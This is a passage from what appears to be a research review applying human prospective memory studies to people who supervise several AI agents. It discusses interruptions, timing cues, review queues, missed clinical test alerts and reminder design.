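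This experiment had no group without breaks, but the next two experiments did. They also separated the effect of breaks from the effect of changing tasks. Some students did the same task for all 240 trials, while others worked through four different tasks. Breaks lasted ten seconds. The table shows the share of target words that students did not respond to.

| Condition | Second experiment (64 students) | Third experiment (87 students) |
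|---|---|---|
| Same task, no breaks | 41% | 16% |
| Changes of task, no breaks | 58% | 24% |
| Same task, with breaks | 61% | 24% |
| Changes of task, with breaks | 70% | 40% |

Breaks increased forgetting in both the second and third experiments. Changes of task also increased it, reliably in the third but less clearly in the second. The third experiment included only students who could still recognise all the target words at the end, so they had not simply forgotten which words to look for. In the second, the pattern was much the same when the researchers counted only the words each student still recognised.

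Finstad and colleagues suggest that people who take a break stop thinking about everything connected with the task. When they start again, the screen reminds them of the word task but not of the extra instruction that came with it. Switching tasks may also make people forget the instruction, by removing surroundings they had come to associate with it.

The researchers also see the result as evidence against the idea that people take every opportunity to think about what they have to do. This is a fair objection to one form of monitoring, but it is weaker against Smith, who could reply that people remember only if they are attending to the intention, and that the students stopped attending to it during the break.

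Well-timed breaks can improve remembering, according to a conference talk by Dodhia and Dismukes (2005) that Finstad and colleagues cite. The talk's title, *A task interrupted is a prospective memory task*, describes the developer's position when B's report arrives while she is reading A's request. A pause just before she turns to B would give her time to form the intention to return to A's request and link it to something she will see again, as Altmann and Trafton's model requires. The ten-second breaks in Finstad and colleagues' study came long after students had learned the instruction, so they did not serve this purpose.

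### An interruption that did no harm

The air traffic simulation by Wilson and colleagues comes closer to a supervisor's work, since participants had to watch many moving objects and respond to several kinds of event. They accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off aircraft leaving it, and changed the altitude of any two about to come too close. They normally pressed H to hand off an aircraft, but once in each five-minute trial, a message beside one aircraft told them to use an arrow key for that one instead. The aircraft flashed for handoff 37 to 117 seconds later, just as the others did, and pressing H for it counted as a memory error.

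In half of the trials, the display switched to a different sector for 27 seconds, and participants had to manage its traffic before returning to their own. Seventy-eight students took part in two sessions of two and a half hours. The researchers excluded four who missed the second session and four who hardly ever performed the deferred action, and analysed 2,052 deferred handoffs by the other 70.

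Errors became more frequent as the retention interval grew from 37 to 117 seconds, but the interruption made no measurable difference to errors or response times. The result is precise enough to make a large effect on errors unlikely. The published estimate and its standard error are compatible with anything from a fifth lower to a quarter higher odds of an error after an interruption, whereas the rise from 10% to 42% in the 2003 experiment multiplied the odds by about 6.5.

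The participants thought otherwise. In a questionnaire, 70% named the deferred handoff as the task that the interruptions had made hardest. Supervisors may be just as unreliable at judging what makes them forget, which matters because much of the evidence on agent supervision comes from interviews and surveys.

Participants again performed worse on some tasks while they held the intention. They took 62 milliseconds longer to hand off ordinary aircraft, and they prevented 82% of conflicts instead of 88%. They accepted new aircraft about as quickly as they did without the intention. The decision-control model can explain the slower handoffs and the unchanged acceptances, because only a handoff could call for the special key, so participants had reason to be more cautious only then. It explains the missed conflicts less well, since pressing an arrow key does not compete with changing an altitude.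 Wilson and colleagues suggest that participants used attention to rehearse the instruction or look at the special aircraft.

*Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Loft, 2014) describes similar costs across a series of these simulations. For a supervisor, this would mean that trying to remember a pending review can make her worse at the one she is doing.

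### Why interruptions harmed some people and not others

Wilson and colleagues tested whether timing could explain the difference, since people may need time to settle an intention before an interruption or to recover after it. They left either 10 or 50 seconds before the interruption and either 0 or 40 seconds after it, and found no sign that a longer gap protected people from interruptions.

The design of the 2003 experiment is also evidence against timing as the explanation. Its students had about ten seconds before the interruption and 15 seconds after it, and many still forgot. In some of the air traffic trials, participants had ten seconds before the interruption and none after it, and the interruption did no measurable harm. Recovery time may matter for other kinds of memory, but even there it does not remove the harm from interruptions. *EEG Correlates of Cognitive Dynamics in Task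 Resumption After Interruptions* (Ülkü, Getzmann and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 people on their memory for the angles of coloured bars. Interruptions hurt their performance whether or not they had an extra second before resuming.

Perhaps the interruption in the air traffic study did no damage because it was too similar to the main task. It doesn't seem to have been easy, since participants had to deal with two conflicts and several other aircraft in under half a minute. Even an easy interruption can do harm, as ten seconds of rest did in the experiments by Finstad and colleagues.

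Similarity between the tasks is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The air traffic participants moved from one sector to another, while the students in 2003 turned from a screen to a paper folder. If people let go of an intention when they leave the setting associated with it, the switch to the folder should have disrupted memory more. The students with the digits fit this idea, because the digits continued while they worked in the folder, so less of their setting changed. But they may equally have had less rehearsal to lose, because they already found it hard to rehearse. Similar tasks can also confuse people, and earlier air traffic research had linked this kind of similarity to memory errors.

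The best explanation, in my view of the evidence as a whole, would be the cue.

The message about the special aircraft appeared beside it, and the aircraft was still on the display when participants came back. The aircraft then flashed, and they had to click on it whether or not they remembered the instruction. This meets both of Altmann and Trafton's conditions, because people saw the cue when they formed the intention and again when they had to act. In the 2003 experiment, the red screen vanished after a second, and nothing in the next task was connected to the slash key.

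An earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues in the same kind of simulation points the same way. Interruptions did not affect deferred handoffs, but they made people slower and more error-prone at returning to a conflict they had put off. A conflict does not flash in advance, so people have to remember it or find it again. But conflicts are also harder to judge than handoffs, which the researchers mention as another possible reason. A direct test would keep the deferred task the same and vary only whether its object is visible after the interruption.

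Practice may have contributed too. The air traffic participants saw one special aircraft in each of 32 trials, so they could learn to expect it, but the students in 2003 saw eight red screens in half an hour.

People forgot more often after longer retention intervals, even with a good cue. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the link between the aircraft and the instruction weakened with time. They contrast their result with a 2001 air traffic study by Stone, Dismukes and Remington, in which people forgot no more after five minutes than after one. Participants in that study had to remember several deferred tasks at once, and each new instruction may have reminded them of the earlier ones.

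### From one intention to a supervisor's several

Most of these experiments gave people one intention at a time, or a few target words that all called for the same key. The developer has to remember to do three different things: answer A, read B's code and check on C. Altmann and Trafton's model suggests that every new deferral makes the older ones harder to retrieve. Wilson and colleagues' explanation of the 2001 result suggests the opposite, that putting off B's refactoring might remind her of A. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether she sees her agents together or one at a time, which would be worth testing with real agents.

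The ongoing task also differs. In the laboratory, it is usually a series of small items unrelated to the intention. A supervisor's ongoing task is often reviewing other agents, so she changes tasks almost every time she defers a review. The results of Finstad and colleagues suggest that this makes forgetting more likely. But agent B's window may look enough like agent A's to remind her of it, which a list of synonyms could not do.

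It is also unclear whether supervisors would forget more or less often than the students did. The experiments tested people after delays of five seconds to about half an hour. The developer may not return to a review for hours, which should make forgetting more likely. But she has more at stake than a student who had to remember to press the slash key, and people monitor more when an experimenter stresses that the deferred task is important.

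In one respect, she has a better chance of recovering from forgetting than the students in the first experiment of 2003, because A's request stays open all afternoon and she can still answer it at 17:00 if something reminds her. The students could press the key at any time during the minute after the task changed, yet 95% of the correct responses came in the first five seconds. Students who didn't press it early seldom remembered to do so later.

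The finding on breaks probably bears most directly on how she plans her day. The calculation for three agents that keep working assumed that she would start the next pending review as soon as she was free. Students with eight free seconds and a blank screen did not reliably remember what they still had to do, and a supervisor who gets up for coffee may not either. If so, reviews will wait longer than the queueing model predicts, even on days when she has plenty of time for them.

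## Is a review tied to an event remembered better than one tied to a time?

A review tied to an event is usually remembered better. In direct comparisons, people have more often remembered to act when something happened than at a set time. The advantage depends on the event being obvious, and the end of an agent's run is often easy to miss. The evidence also comes from people who pressed keys, phoned a researcher or wore a badge at work, not from people supervising AI agents.

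### Checking the clock

At 14:20 the developer decides to look at agent C at 15:00, so she will have to notice the time herself. A clock in the corner of the screen has limited use as a reminder because she must first remember to check it, as Conte (2015) points out about clocks in *Comparing Time and Event Based Prospective Memory*.

In 1982 Harris and Wilkins asked people to hold up cards after intervals of 3 or 9 minutes while they watched a film. Participants looked at the clock more often as the moment to act came closer. Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith (2026), in *Temporal dynamics*, describe the model that came out of this experiment, known as test-wait-test-exit:

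1. **Test.** The person checks whether it is time to act.
2. **Wait.** If it is too early, she goes back to her other work for a while.
3. **Test again.** She checks once more, and goes on waiting and checking until the time comes.
4. **Exit.** She acts and stops checking.

The model does not set the length of each wait. If the developer always waited half the remaining time, she would check at 14:40, 14:50, 14:55 and between 14:57 and 14:58. Psychologists call this pattern J-shaped because checks are rare at first and frequent near the end. She can forget the review during any of the waits. If she gets absorbed in a bug at 14:41 and does not think of C again, she will miss the review even though she checked at 14:40.

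Fakour Manavi and colleagues use another theory, the attentional-gate model, to explain what happens during the wait. In this model, an internal clock produces pulses, and more of them reach a mental counter when the person pays attention to time. An absorbing bug should therefore make forty minutes feel shorter, so that she looks at the clock too late.

When a person checks the clock seems to matter more than how often. Fakour Manavi and colleagues cite two studies in which checks close to the due time predicted success, while the total number of checks did not. The total did matter in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* (Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues, 2011), in which 107 healthy adults had to press a key every 30 seconds while comparing words or pictures. They had to press a button to see a stopwatch, and those who looked less often left longer gaps between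 key presses. This result is compatible with the other two studies, because no check is far from the due time when the interval is only 30 seconds.

Volle and colleagues also tested 45 patients with brain damage. Those with damage at the very front of the right frontal lobe let about 48 seconds pass between key presses, compared with about 32 for the other patients. But they did no worse than the others when the cue was an animal's name or picture. Remembering to act at a set time may therefore rely on partly different brain regions from remembering to act in response to an event. If so, someone who reliably responds to agents' reports could still be poor at remembering reviews set for a particular time.

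### Direct comparisons

Conte asked participants to decide whether strings of letters were words. Some also had to respond when they saw a particular type of word, and others when a set time had passed. The delay was 1, 3 or 6 minutes. Participants with the event-based task remembered to respond more often than those with the time-based task, but their word decisions also slowed more. They probably slowed more because they had to examine every word for the target, whereas people who wait for a time can ignore the clock between checks.

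Sellen, Louie and colleagues, in *What brings intentions to mind?*, compared event-based and time-based tasks in a workplace. Staff wore electronic badges and spent a week on each task. For the event-based task, they were asked to press the badge whenever they entered a common area, and for the time-based task, every two hours from a set time in the morning. They were also asked to press it whenever they thought about the task. Conte reports that staff thought about the time-based task more often but did worse at it.

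Only one participant did better with the time-based task. In an interview afterwards, this person explained that an event at the same time every day had served as a reminder to press the badge. The developer could use a daily event the same way if, for example, her team always met at 15:00.

Kvavilashvili and Fisher (2007) asked young adults to phone a researcher, either at an agreed time or after receiving a text message. According to Conte, 80% of those who waited for the message called within ten minutes of it, compared with 53% of those who had to remember the time. Nobody in the paper's three studies forgot to call, but some called late, which was the usual failure and resembles the developer remembering the migration at 17:00.

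The other two studies used only agreed times, and 59% and 78% of participants called on time. The 78% almost matches the result for the text message, but the study with that result included older adults as well as young ones, so the groups are not directly comparable. Still, people evidently can remember well when given only a time, and the 27-point gap in the third study is not a fixed measure of how much an event helps. Telling participants that a punctual call was very important made no significant difference.

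A text message is also an unusually good cue because it normally comes with a sound or a vibration and arrives on a device that can make the call. Since the researcher sent it, it was close to being a reminder. A dot that stops blinking in another window is a much weaker cue, so the developer should expect a smaller benefit.

The participants who called late after the message all gave valid reasons for not calling at once. They could not act when the event happened, and neither could the developer when B's report arrived. If the event comes at a bad moment, she has to put off the review again, and B will not send a second report.

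### Longer waits and practice

A time-based task generally becomes harder to remember as the wait grows. Fakour Manavi and colleagues combined 93 comparisons of shorter and longer intervals from 22 studies. On average, people scored 0.67 standard deviations higher with the shorter interval (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.09). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with a short interval did better than about three quarters of people with a long one.

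Results vary so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to any single case. The published variance implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.93 across studies, which is larger than the average effect. If those effects are normally distributed, about a quarter of studies should favour the longer interval. In one study, both healthy people and patients with head injuries did better after 45 minutes than after 10. The review also found signs of publication bias, although a standard correction left the average unchanged.

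The studies may disagree partly because they tested different delays. Nigro and colleagues compared five minutes with ten in children aged 7 to 11, and found that 11 of 20 children acted on time after five minutes but only one did after ten. In *Prospective Memory in Dynamic Environments*, Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001) tested delays of up to five minutes, and participants did as well after five minutes as after one. But they made more errors when they had more simulated aircraft to direct. They also did worse when they had to repeat a text aloud as they heard it, presumably because this stopped them from rehearsing the instruction. For a review due in a few minutes, the developer's workload could therefore matter more than the exact length of the wait.

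Fakour Manavi and colleagues suggest that people waiting longer than about ten minutes find it too demanding to keep checking the clock and rely more on their own sense of time. The children in Nigro's study did check less often when they waited ten minutes instead of five. But only three of the studies in the review recorded clock checks, so the explanation is tentative.

A review tied to an event is still easier to forget after a longer delay. The same review article cites experiments by McBride and colleagues in which people were more likely to miss an event that came later. The article did not test whether delay harms time-based or event-based remembering more, so it cannot show which type of cue is safer for a review due at the end of the day.

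Practice can make people better at acting at a set time, provided their other work is easy. In *The Practice Effect on Time-Based Prospective Memory* (Guo, Liu and Huang, 2019), students pressed a key once a minute while they compared letters on a screen. A press counted as correct if it came within five seconds of the due time. One group had practised the timed key press 30 times, with feedback, and the other had practised only the letter task. An hour later, both groups took a test with four timed key presses.

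In the easy version, students compared each letter with the one before it. Those who had practised were on time for 89% of the key presses, compared with 64% for the others. In the hard version, they compared each letter with the one two places back, and practice made almost no difference (54% compared with 50%). In the first experiment, students who had practised checked the clock more often in both versions, but their checks came clearly closer to the due time only in the easy version, where the average gap fell from 24 seconds to 16.

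A second experiment added a 0.6-second pause after each letter in the hard version. Students who had practised made 67% of the key presses on time, compared with 52% for the others. Guo and colleagues conclude that practice helps when people have enough attention to spare. The first experiment supports this. The second adds less support than it seems to, because although practice raised the on-time rate by 15 percentage points with the pauses and by 4 without them, the difference between those gains is only about one standard error, based on the published figures.

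A developer reviewing code is probably closer to the hard version. Her deadlines also vary between agents, so she cannot practise a single interval. Checking all her agents every half hour might bring her closer to the students' situation, though the experiments tested an interval of only one minute.

### When an event is a poor cue

"When B finishes" is an event-based cue only if the developer can notice B finishing from where she is working, as participants could notice the flashing aircraft in the simulation by Wilson and colleagues. If B reports in a window behind the bug tracker, she has to remember to look there. She then keeps checking, as she would with a clock, but without knowing when B will finish.

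The event should also be simple to recognise. *Varying the Complexity of the Prospective Memory Decision Process* compared two instructions in an air traffic simulation. Participants forgot the deferred task more often when an aircraft could qualify by meeting either of two conditions than when there was only one. With two conditions, they were also slower to accept aircraft and detect conflicts. If the developer planned to check B's work "when it finishes or when it changes the login code", she would also have two conditions to watch for.

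Some reviews depend on several conditions. She may want to read B's code only when B has finished, the tests have passed and a colleague has merged a related change. Such a review could be even harder to remember, because no single event marks the moment to do it. This is an inference, since the experiment tested alternatives and not combinations. If software checked all three conditions and showed one signal, she wouldn't have to combine them herself.

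Even a visible and simple event can be a weak reminder if it looks like many routine ones. Agents may send dozens of completion messages a day, most of which may need only a glance. Like the familiar target words in Einstein and McDaniel's 1990 experiment, a routine message that B has finished may not remind the developer of her particular doubt about its error handling. A message that included the doubt would be a better cue, but she would have to write the doubt down when she assigned the work.

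An event can also come before the work is ready for review. B may report that it has finished when it has written the code, although the automated tests need another 20 minutes. If the developer looks straight away, she cannot yet decide whether to accept the refactoring, and she has to defer the review again, this time without B's report to remind her. The end of the tests would be a better cue because she could act on it at once.

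The plan to look at C at 15:00 has a different weakness, because the time is fixed regardless of when the run ends. If C's test fails at 14:35, C sits idle for 25 minutes even if the developer remembers to check. If the test is still running at 15:00, she has nothing to judge and must choose a new time, which she could also forget. The end of the run is the better cue in both cases, as long as she can see or hear it.

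But C may hang and never report, so she also needs a time to check on it if no report has come. "When C finishes, or at 15:00" is an intention with two alternative conditions, the kind that led to more errors in the air traffic simulation. She can avoid having to remember both by setting an alarm for 15:00, which turns the time into an event.

### Better cues for common deferrals

The table applies this research to seven things a supervisor might tell herself when she puts off a review. The ways of failing and the suggested cues are inferences that nobody has tested with people who supervise AI agents.

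| Deferral | Cue it relies on | How it fails | Cue that would probably serve better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll check B's refactoring in a minute." | None | No event or definite time brings the check to mind. | Her next definite action, such as sending the answer to B's question |
| "I'll read the code when B finishes." | B's report | The report appears in a hidden window, or before the tests are done. | The end of the tests, with a signal in the window where she is working |
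| "I'll look at C at 15:00." | A clock time | She does not check the clock, or the run ends early or late. | The end of C's run, with an alarm at 15:00 in case no report comes |
| "I'll answer A after I've fixed this bug." | The end of her own task | The fix has no clear end, or leads straight into another task. | Saving the finished fix to the shared code, with A's request still in view |
| "I'll approve the release when the tests pass and the backup is ready." | Two events together | She notices one and does not connect it with the other. | One signal that appears only when both conditions are met |
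| "I'll look closely the next time an agent changes the payment code." | A rare event among many similar ones | The request looks like the ones she approves every day. | A distinctive warning on requests that affect the payment code |
| "I'll see tomorrow whether the change works for customers." | A date | The wait is long, and nothing the next morning is connected with the change. | Something she does every morning, such as opening the error report |

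Several of the suggested cues are the supervisor's own actions. She will almost certainly notice that she has sent an answer, and at that moment she is between tasks and free to act. But in experiments by Finstad and colleagues, breaks and changes of task made people forget more often, so finishing a task may not be enough to remind her of a review. The row for A therefore also keeps the request in view. If she plans to answer A after saving the fix, and A's window is next to the code at that point, she has a definite moment to act and a visible reminder of what to do.

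## Does a visible list of pending reviews prevent forgetting?

A visible list can prevent a lot of forgetting if the supervisor looks at it. In laboratory experiments, people who could mark their intentions on the screen forgot fewer of them. In clinics, though, doctors have failed to follow up on abnormal test results that arrived in an electronic list, including many that they had opened. None of this evidence comes from people who supervise AI agents.

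### Marking an intention on the screen

Psychologists call it intention offloading when a person stores an intention outside her head, such as in a note, a list or an alarm. Most laboratory tasks don't allow this, but *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) presents one that does.

Participants saw ten numbered circles in a box and had to drag them to the bottom edge in order. At the start of each trial they read an instruction to drag one or three of the circles to a different edge when their turn came. They could rely on memory or immediately move any of those circles next to its assigned edge, so that its odd position would remind them later. Gilbert compares this to leaving an object by the front door. Half of the 100 participants also had to answer an arithmetic question partway through each trial.

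People moved circles in advance more often when they had three to remember, and more often in the group interrupted by arithmetic. Accuracy stayed above 88% in every condition, and the interruption did not significantly affect it. Gilbert then fixed the circles in place for another 100 people, who had to rely on memory, and the interrupted group did worse. People in the first experiment seem to have made up for the interruption by setting more markers. The arithmetic also lengthened the wait for the first special circle, from about 7 seconds to 12 in the second experiment, so some of the harm may have come from the longer wait rather than from distraction.

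In two larger experiments, with 996 people in the analysis, some participants could mark circles and others could not. In the easier version, marking raised accuracy with three special circles from 88% to only 91%. In the harder one, where participants had to arrange eight letters into a word before they started and recognised the special circles by colour instead of number, marking raised accuracy from 80% to 89%. The benefit can be much larger when people have more to remember. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in which people forgot about 45% of their intentions without reminders and about 5% with them.

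### Deciding what to write down

Setting a marker takes effort, so people have to judge when it is worthwhile. Gilbert and his colleagues tested this judgement by offering people 10 points for each intention they remembered unaided, or fewer points for each one they remembered with reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of intentions unaided and all of them with reminders averages 5.5 points per intention without reminders, so she should refuse reminders at 5 points and accept them at 6. In several studies, people chose reminders more often than was best for their score. They tended to underrate their memory, and they seemed to want to avoid mental effort, since the bias shrank when the researchers paid them for good performance.

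Much the same happens when people intend to do something at a particular time. Tsai and Gilbert (2025), in *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, asked people to press a key after 10, 20 or 30 seconds while they did a demanding memory task. Reminders improved accuracy, and people set more of them for longer delays. Their choices depended at least partly on how much they believed they needed reminders, regardless of their actual need.

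Writing down too much would be a fairly harmless mistake for a supervisor, but people also write down too little. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, older adults were overconfident and did not set enough reminders to make up for their poorer memory. Habit also matters, since people who had to use one method in the first half of an experiment tended to keep it when they could choose freely. So a supervisor who managed one agent without a list may still not use one when she has three.

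If a queue records every request automatically, she doesn't have to decide which ones to record. A's request goes into it whether or not she thinks she will remember the migration. However, the software can only record what passes through it, so the queue won't include her plan to look at C at 15:00 unless she enters it herself.

### When the list fails

People tend to write down what matters most to them. In an experiment described by Gilbert and colleagues, participants were much more likely to set reminders for intentions that carried a larger reward. This freed them to remember more of the less valuable ones, but if the reminders fail, a person may remember only the less important items.

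In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested what happens when reminders disappear. They asked 320 students to learn pairs of words. Whenever the first word of a pair appeared in a later task, the students had to press the space bar and then type the second word. Some students never had reminders. In a first session, the others saw the word pairs at the top of the screen during the task, but not during the wait before it. Before a second session, the researchers told some of these students that the reminders would definitely appear and the rest that there was a 50% chance, then withheld the reminders from about half of each group.

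With the pairs on the screen, students responded correctly to about three quarters of the words, compared with about a quarter for students who never had reminders. When the pairs failed to appear, students who had been certain they would see them responded correctly to 15%, compared with 29% for similar students who had never had reminders. Dupre and Ball call this difference suggestive because the statistical evidence for it is weak. Their evidence about what the students were thinking is stronger. When asked at intervals during the wait, students who fully trusted the reminders said they were thinking about the intention about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for students without reminders.

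Trust in a list therefore seems to free attention for other work. This is mostly a benefit for a supervisor, because in several of the experiments on forgetting, a pending intention made people worse at their other tasks. But if the list is incomplete, she has less of her own memory to rely on. Students also missed a quarter of the words while the answers were in front of them.

A software queue can fail without any obvious sign. Cubeo AI's *Review pending approvals on the Dashboard*, a guide to the company's platform for AI agents, describes a single tab that collects requests from all of a user's agents. When nothing is pending, the tab shows "All clear" and a message that nothing needs the user's attention. If the browser loses its connection, new requests do not appear until the user refreshes the page. A user whose list was empty when the connection dropped would have no reason to doubt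 the message. Showing the time of the last update would help her tell an empty list from a stale one.

According to the guide, the tab contains approvals and questions. B's finished refactoring is neither, so a queue built this way could be empty while she still had B's code to read.

### One intention instead of many

The developer can forget to open even a complete and reliable list. Gilbert separates two parts of a delayed intention: remembering that something needs doing, and remembering what it is. A knot in a handkerchief helps with the first, and a written note of an appointment helps with the second, but only if the person remembers to consult the note. When the developer moves her three reviews into a list, she still has to remember one thing, which is to open the list.

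Suppose a supervisor has an 80% chance of remembering each of three reviews unaided, and the chances are independent. She will remember all three about 51% of the time and forget all three less than 1% of the time. If she instead puts them in a list and has an 80% chance of opening it, she will remember all three 80% of the time and none of them 20% of the time. She remembers 2.4 reviews on average in both cases, but with the list, any lapse affects all three. In practice, her chance of opening the list should be higher than 80%, because opening the same list can become a habit and she gets many chances to open it in an afternoon.

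Gilbert's larger experiments included a test outside the laboratory, which showed a similar pattern. Participants received a personal web link and could earn 25 cents for visiting it on each of three named days in the following week. The analysis included only people who had said they intended to claim all three payments. Of these, 47% claimed none and 28% claimed all three. A saved link could take them to the right page, but it did not remind them to visit on the named days. Forgetting may not explain every missed payment, since some people may have lost the link or decided that 25 cents was not worth the trouble.

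A brain-imaging study reviewed by Gilbert and colleagues fits this account. After people set reminders, activity changed in a region that seems to hold the content of an intention, but it did not decrease in a region the researchers associate with readiness to act. They suggest that people may still need to remember that there is something to do, though brain activity is indirect evidence for this.

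Participants didn't have this problem with the circles because they had to look at the box to do their main task. A review queue has this advantage only if it is in the window where the supervisor works. If it is in another tab, she needs something to make her open it, such as an alert or a rule that she checks the queue whenever she answers an agent.

### Test results that doctors opened and dropped

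The best evidence on lists at work comes from medicine. In the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system, doctors receive abnormal test results as alerts in the electronic patient record. A window showing the alerts for all their patients opens when they log on, so it closely resembles a review queue. Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 alerts about X-rays and other scans at a Houston centre in 2007 and 2008 (*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*). Singh and Thomas (2010) then did the same for 1,163 alerts about laboratory tests (*Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*).

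| | Imaging alerts | Laboratory alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the alert within two weeks | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| Nobody acted on the result within about a month | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Nobody acted, among opened alerts | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Nobody acted, among unopened alerts | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Neither study found a significant difference in follow-up between opened and unopened alerts. In the two studies combined, staff failed to act on 6.8% of the opened alerts and 9.8% of the unopened ones, so opening an alert may help a little. But someone had opened about four fifths of the alerts that led to no timely action. Staff also acted on some results whose alerts nobody had opened, because they had found the result in the patient's record or heard about it from the radiologist. Whether someone opened an item is therefore a poor guide to whether they dealt with it.

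The design of the window may have contributed, because an alert disappeared from the list as soon as a doctor opened it. A doctor who read a result between two patients and meant to order a scan later had to remember to do so without a reminder, just as the developer does after reading half of A's request. Unopened alerts disappeared after two weeks. Singh and colleagues did not measure how often doctors forgot and how often something else went wrong, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

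The researchers checked that the cases were real failures. For 131 of the imaging alerts, the records showed no action. Twenty of these needed none, for instance because the patient was already receiving care. The researchers phoned about the other 111 and found that 92 lacked follow-up. Counting from the records alone would have overstated the problem by about 40%. A week after the calls, doctors had taken the appropriate action in half of the 92 cases. Twenty-six of the results led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer.

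These figures don't show how much the list helped, because the studies didn't compare against a clinic without one. Singh and colleagues think that clinics without a list probably do worse. In these studies, doctors who had a list still dropped roughly one abnormal result in fourteen.

Sending an alert to a second person did not help and may have made matters worse. Of the alerts sent to two people, 24% went unopened and 8.7% received no timely action, compared with 12% and 6.6% of those sent to one. After adjustment for other differences, such as the type of test, the odds of both failures were about twice as high with two recipients. The study did not assign second recipients at random. The system sent a second alert when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the test, and those cases may have been harder to follow up for other reasons. But seven of the doctors who received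 a phone call volunteered that the result was someone else's responsibility.

Later work suggests that the length of the list also matters. Dark Daily's *Electronic Health Record Systems Plagued by Issue of ‘Alert Overload’* (2013) reports a survey in which 29.8% of primary care physicians had overlooked results from the alert system at least once. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011) draws on focus groups with 44 staff, including doctors who received many seemingly unnecessary alerts unrelated to abnormal results. A systematic review, *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (2021), describes interviews with 37 physicians who blamed overloaded inboxes and unclear responsibility.

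A supervisor of several agents could have a list about as long as a physician's. *Prioritization of Free-Text Clinical Documents* (2015) cites an estimate that a full-time primary care physician reviews about 930 blood results and 60 pathology or radiology reports a week. Three agents that together request a review every four minutes would produce 600 requests in a 40-hour week. Code review is a different task, though, and most code reviews take longer than reading a blood count.

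### Deferred email

Many people already keep a list of deferred work in their email inbox. Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues studied this habit through interviews and usage logs in *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019). People were more likely to put off a message if it called for a reply, careful reading, or opening a link or attachment. Their workload and the sender's importance also affected the decision. To find a message again, they flagged it or marked it as unread.

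People tend to defer a request to approve a migration because it needs both careful reading and a reply. If the developer marked a half-finished request as unread, it would stay visible, but she would lose her place in it and could no longer tell it from a request she had never opened.

### Designing a review queue

The table shows what the developer's queue might contain at 15:10 if it avoided these problems.

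| Agent | Review | Due since | State | Note for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve the migration | 14:20 (50 min) | Opened, undecided; agent stopped | Halfway through the request; check the backup |
| B | Check the refactoring | 14:21 (49 min) | Not opened; agent free | Doubt about error handling |
| C | Follow up on the test | 15:00 (10 min) | Not opened; run in progress | Look for repeated failures |

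All three are in one queue because a separate list for each agent would give her three places to remember to look, and she would probably neglect any agent she was not working with. The nearest test is the experiment with ParallelPilot's dashboard, which did not cover deferred reviews. A drawback of a single queue is that if she works straight down it, she may switch agents with every item and have to work out again what each one was doing. An option to group the list by agent would help.

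The order of reviews affects the longest waits more than the average wait. In the earlier example of three agents that keep working, the average review takes 12 minutes to complete whether she starts with the oldest or the newest. But if she always takes the newest, the standard deviation rises from 12 minutes to 28, because old reviews stay at the bottom while new ones arrive. Oldest first is therefore the safer default, except when a short review is holding up an agent. If A's request takes 2 minutes and B's code takes 20, doing A first delays B by 2 minutes, whereas doing B first leaves A idle for another 20. These results come from a model that assumes she forgets nothing, and none of the studies above compared different orders with real users.

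The queue needs to treat "opened" and "decided" as separate states, and should remove an item only when the supervisor has decided. The Houston results give the strongest reason for this. Singh and colleagues proposed keeping alerts on the screen until the doctor signs a statement of the action taken, but they did not test the idea. Keeping items until a decision is made will lengthen the list, and a long list is easier to ignore, so the queue also needs a quick way to cancel a review and record who cancelled it.

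Each item needs one named owner, even if colleagues can see it and take it over. The evidence for this is the comparison between alerts with one and two recipients, which is only suggestive. There also needs to be a rule for when the owner is away. In a survey of health care providers, *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* (2007), respondents rated a standard procedure for handling results while the person who ordered the test was away as the most helpful suggestion. This rating reflects their opinion and doesn't show that such a procedure reduces missed results.

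Showing the age of each item helps her see what she has neglected and helps a team judge whether reviews are happening at all. Age should be counted from when the review first fell due, because if the clock restarted with each deferral, a review she had put off five times would look new. Cubeo AI shows when each request arrived and marks it as urgent once it has waited more than 24 hours or is blocking at least three other tasks. Under that rule, A's request from 14:20 could go unmarked all afternoon and overnight while the agent sat idle. A shorter limit for stopped agents would suit her better. The guide gives no evidence for its thresholds, and none of the medical studies tested a display of age on its own.

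Finally, the note for resuming supplies what the developer would otherwise have to remember or reconstruct. Cubeo AI's cards show the agent, the proposed action and a link to the conversation, and the user can expand them to see the exact inputs. They don't include the developer's own doubt about the error handling, which she would have to type in when she defers the review. The note should also give the cue for acting, such as "when the tests finish". According to Gilbert and colleagues, reminders of the cue may work better than reminders of the action alone.

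Stored context helps a supervisor only if she reads it. On Cubeo AI's cards, she can approve a request without opening its inputs, and the guide suggests the tab to people who want to clear a backlog in one pass. The guide also warns that a destructive action takes effect as soon as the user approves it and that the user cannot undo it. A supervisor who returns to 14 waiting requests could approve them all in a minute without reading any of their inputs.

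## What makes a reminder bring the supervisor back?

Reminders work best when they reach the supervisor at a time she can act, name the decision she has to make, and are rarely unnecessary. A reminder here means any signal about a pending review after the first request. The evidence on timing comes from simulated air traffic control, and the evidence on content comes from word tasks. The evidence on frequency comes largely from a Microsoft trial of reminders about overdue code reviews. None of these studies involved people supervising AI agents.

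### A signal at the moment to act

Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011), in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, used a simulation much like the one in Wilson and colleagues' study. For a few aircraft, participants had to perform a different action instead of accepting them in the usual way. In two experiments, an aid on the display showed which aircraft these were and what to do with them.

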